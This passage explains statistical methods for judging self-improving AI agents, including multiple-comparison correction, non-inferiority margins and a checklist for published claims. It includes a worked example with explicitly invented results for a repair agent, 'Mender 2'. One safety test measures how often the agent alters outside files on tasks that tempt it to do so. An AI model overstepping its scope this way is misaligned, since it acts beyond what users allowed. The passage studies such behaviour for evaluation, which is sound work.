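A team that can pick a success from several attempts needs to correct for the number of attempts. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 slightly harmful versions on the same data and allowed any that passed to be released. At least one harmful version got through in 97.5% of trials. When they divided the permitted error by 100, this fell to 3.0%. A list of gains needs the same correction. RSI-Env's main results contain 48 changes in score, so two or three would pass a 5% threshold by chance even if no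 agent had changed.

*Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares AI agents with people at working out what unfamiliar software does. It treats 18 comparisons as one family when correcting for chance results. To claim that a modified agent has reached the level of the best people, it requires both an improvement on the agent's starting version and non-inferiority to those people.

Such a rule often rejects good versions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on a public data set of digits, the rule kept the old model every time because there was too little data. If Mender 2 really is 5 points better at repairs and no worse elsewhere, and three independent tests each have 80% power, it will pass all three only 51% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 930 reports for the repair test and larger safety and abstention tests.

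*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) sets a stricter limit for safety and abstention. Each test case runs three to five times, and every run must pass, because one forbidden action in five runs is still a breach. This makes sense for checking that a team's earlier fixes still hold. But as a limit on the rate of violations, it favours small tests, which are less likely to reveal a rare violation.

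### Mender 2 through all five tests

The developers write down their rule before they open any held-out tasks. They will release Mender 2 at 2 dollars per report if it meets all of these conditions:

- The 95% interval for the gain in repairs lies above zero.
- The rate at which it alters outside files is below 1% on ordinary reports, and at most 5 points above Mender 1's on tasks that tempt it to do so.
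- Its paired success on the abstention test is at most 5 points below Mender 1's.

They use 95% one-sided limits for safety and abstention. For scientific work, they will run both versions on the 48 public tasks of FrontierCS 2 and claim a gain there only if the repair test has already succeeded. This fixed order means they don't get two chances to claim a gain. The scientific result does not affect the release, and neither do the results at 50 cents and 10 dollars, which show where the gain holds.

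Here are the invented results. The "only one" column counts the tasks on which only one version repaired the report, altered a file or passed, with Mender 2's count first.

| Test | Mender 1 | Mender 2 | Only one | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs at 2 dollars | 320 of 640 | 358 of 640 | 88, 50 | +5.9 (2.4 to 9.5) |
| Outside files altered, tempting tasks | 30 of 300 | 34 of 300 | 20, 16 | +1.3 (at most 4.6) |
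| Matched pairs passed | 260 of 500 | 255 of 500 | 47, 52 | −1.0 (at worst −4.3) |
| FrontierCS 2 tasks passed | 14 of 48 | 17 of 48 | 8, 5 | +6.3 (−8 to 21) |
| Repairs at 50 cents | 192 of 640 | 128 of 640 | 32, 96 | −10.0 (−13.4 to −6.6) |
| Repairs at 10 dollars | 381 of 640 | 387 of 640 | 68, 62 | +0.9 (−2.6 to 4.4) |

If *b* and *c* are the two numbers in the "only one" column, the standard error of the difference is

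$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For repairs at 2 dollars this is 1.8 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.6 points on either side of the 5.9-point gain.

On the 640 ordinary reports, Mender 2 altered an outside file once, so the upper limit on its rate is 0.7%. On the tempting tasks, it did slightly worse than Mender 1, but the results rule out an increase of more than 4.6 points. Mender 2 passed this test narrowly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a 97.5% one-sided limit, and by that standard the increase could be as much as 5.3 points and Mender 2 would have failed. It also passed the abstention test narrowly, and would have failed with five fewer pairs in its favour.

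Mender 2 meets every condition, so the developers release it at 2 dollars per report. Users who want to spend only 50 cents per report should keep Mender 1. Mender 2 also gives users who will spend 10 dollars per report no clear reason to switch. Over 10,000 reports at 2 dollars each, Mender 2 would repair about 590 more than Mender 1. The 6,000 dollars spent on the search therefore comes to about 10 dollars per extra repair.

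The result on scientific work is too uncertain to show whether Mender 2 is better. The measured gain of 6.3 points is larger than the gain in repairs, but the true difference could be anywhere from 8 points worse to 21 points better. Detecting a true gain of 6.3 points would take about 540 tasks, several times as many as FrontierCS 2 has, including its private ones. The developers should therefore make no claim about scientific work. Reporting "no significant difference" would also be misleading, because it could be read as saying that the agents are equally good.

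Published tests have the same problem. *Stateful CARS* (2026), on agents that must follow policies, set a margin of 0.10 in advance but had only 15 tasks. Four of its six comparisons failed the non-inferiority test only because the intervals were too wide. Two comparisons with the same configuration gave differences of −0.133 and +0.133.

Mender's intervals could also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models understate the standard error by 40% to 60%. If that were true here, the margin for repairs would be 6 to 9 points instead of 3.6, and the gain would no longer be clear. The developers can check by running Mender 1 twice on the same reports and comparing the two runs, as that paper does with its models. If the resulting intervals often exclude zero, they are too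 narrow. If several reports come from one project, the developers should also treat each project as a unit when they calculate the interval, because its reports are likely to succeed or fail together.

### A checklist for a published claim

- Did any of the test tasks influence the changes to the agent or the choice between candidates?
- Did the old version run with the same model, budget and feedback as the new one?
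- How different were the test tasks from the practice tasks, and does the claim go further than that?
- Does the grader accept correct work and reject work that only looks right?
- Are the scores before and after published for every test, including safety, abstention and any abilities that got worse?
- How many tasks, attempts and separate improvement runs are behind each result, and do the intervals cover the kind of chance that matters for the claim?
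- If the claim is that nothing got worse, did the researchers fix a margin in advance, and do the results rule out a larger loss?
- How many versions, benchmarks and budgets did the researchers compare before they chose which result to report?
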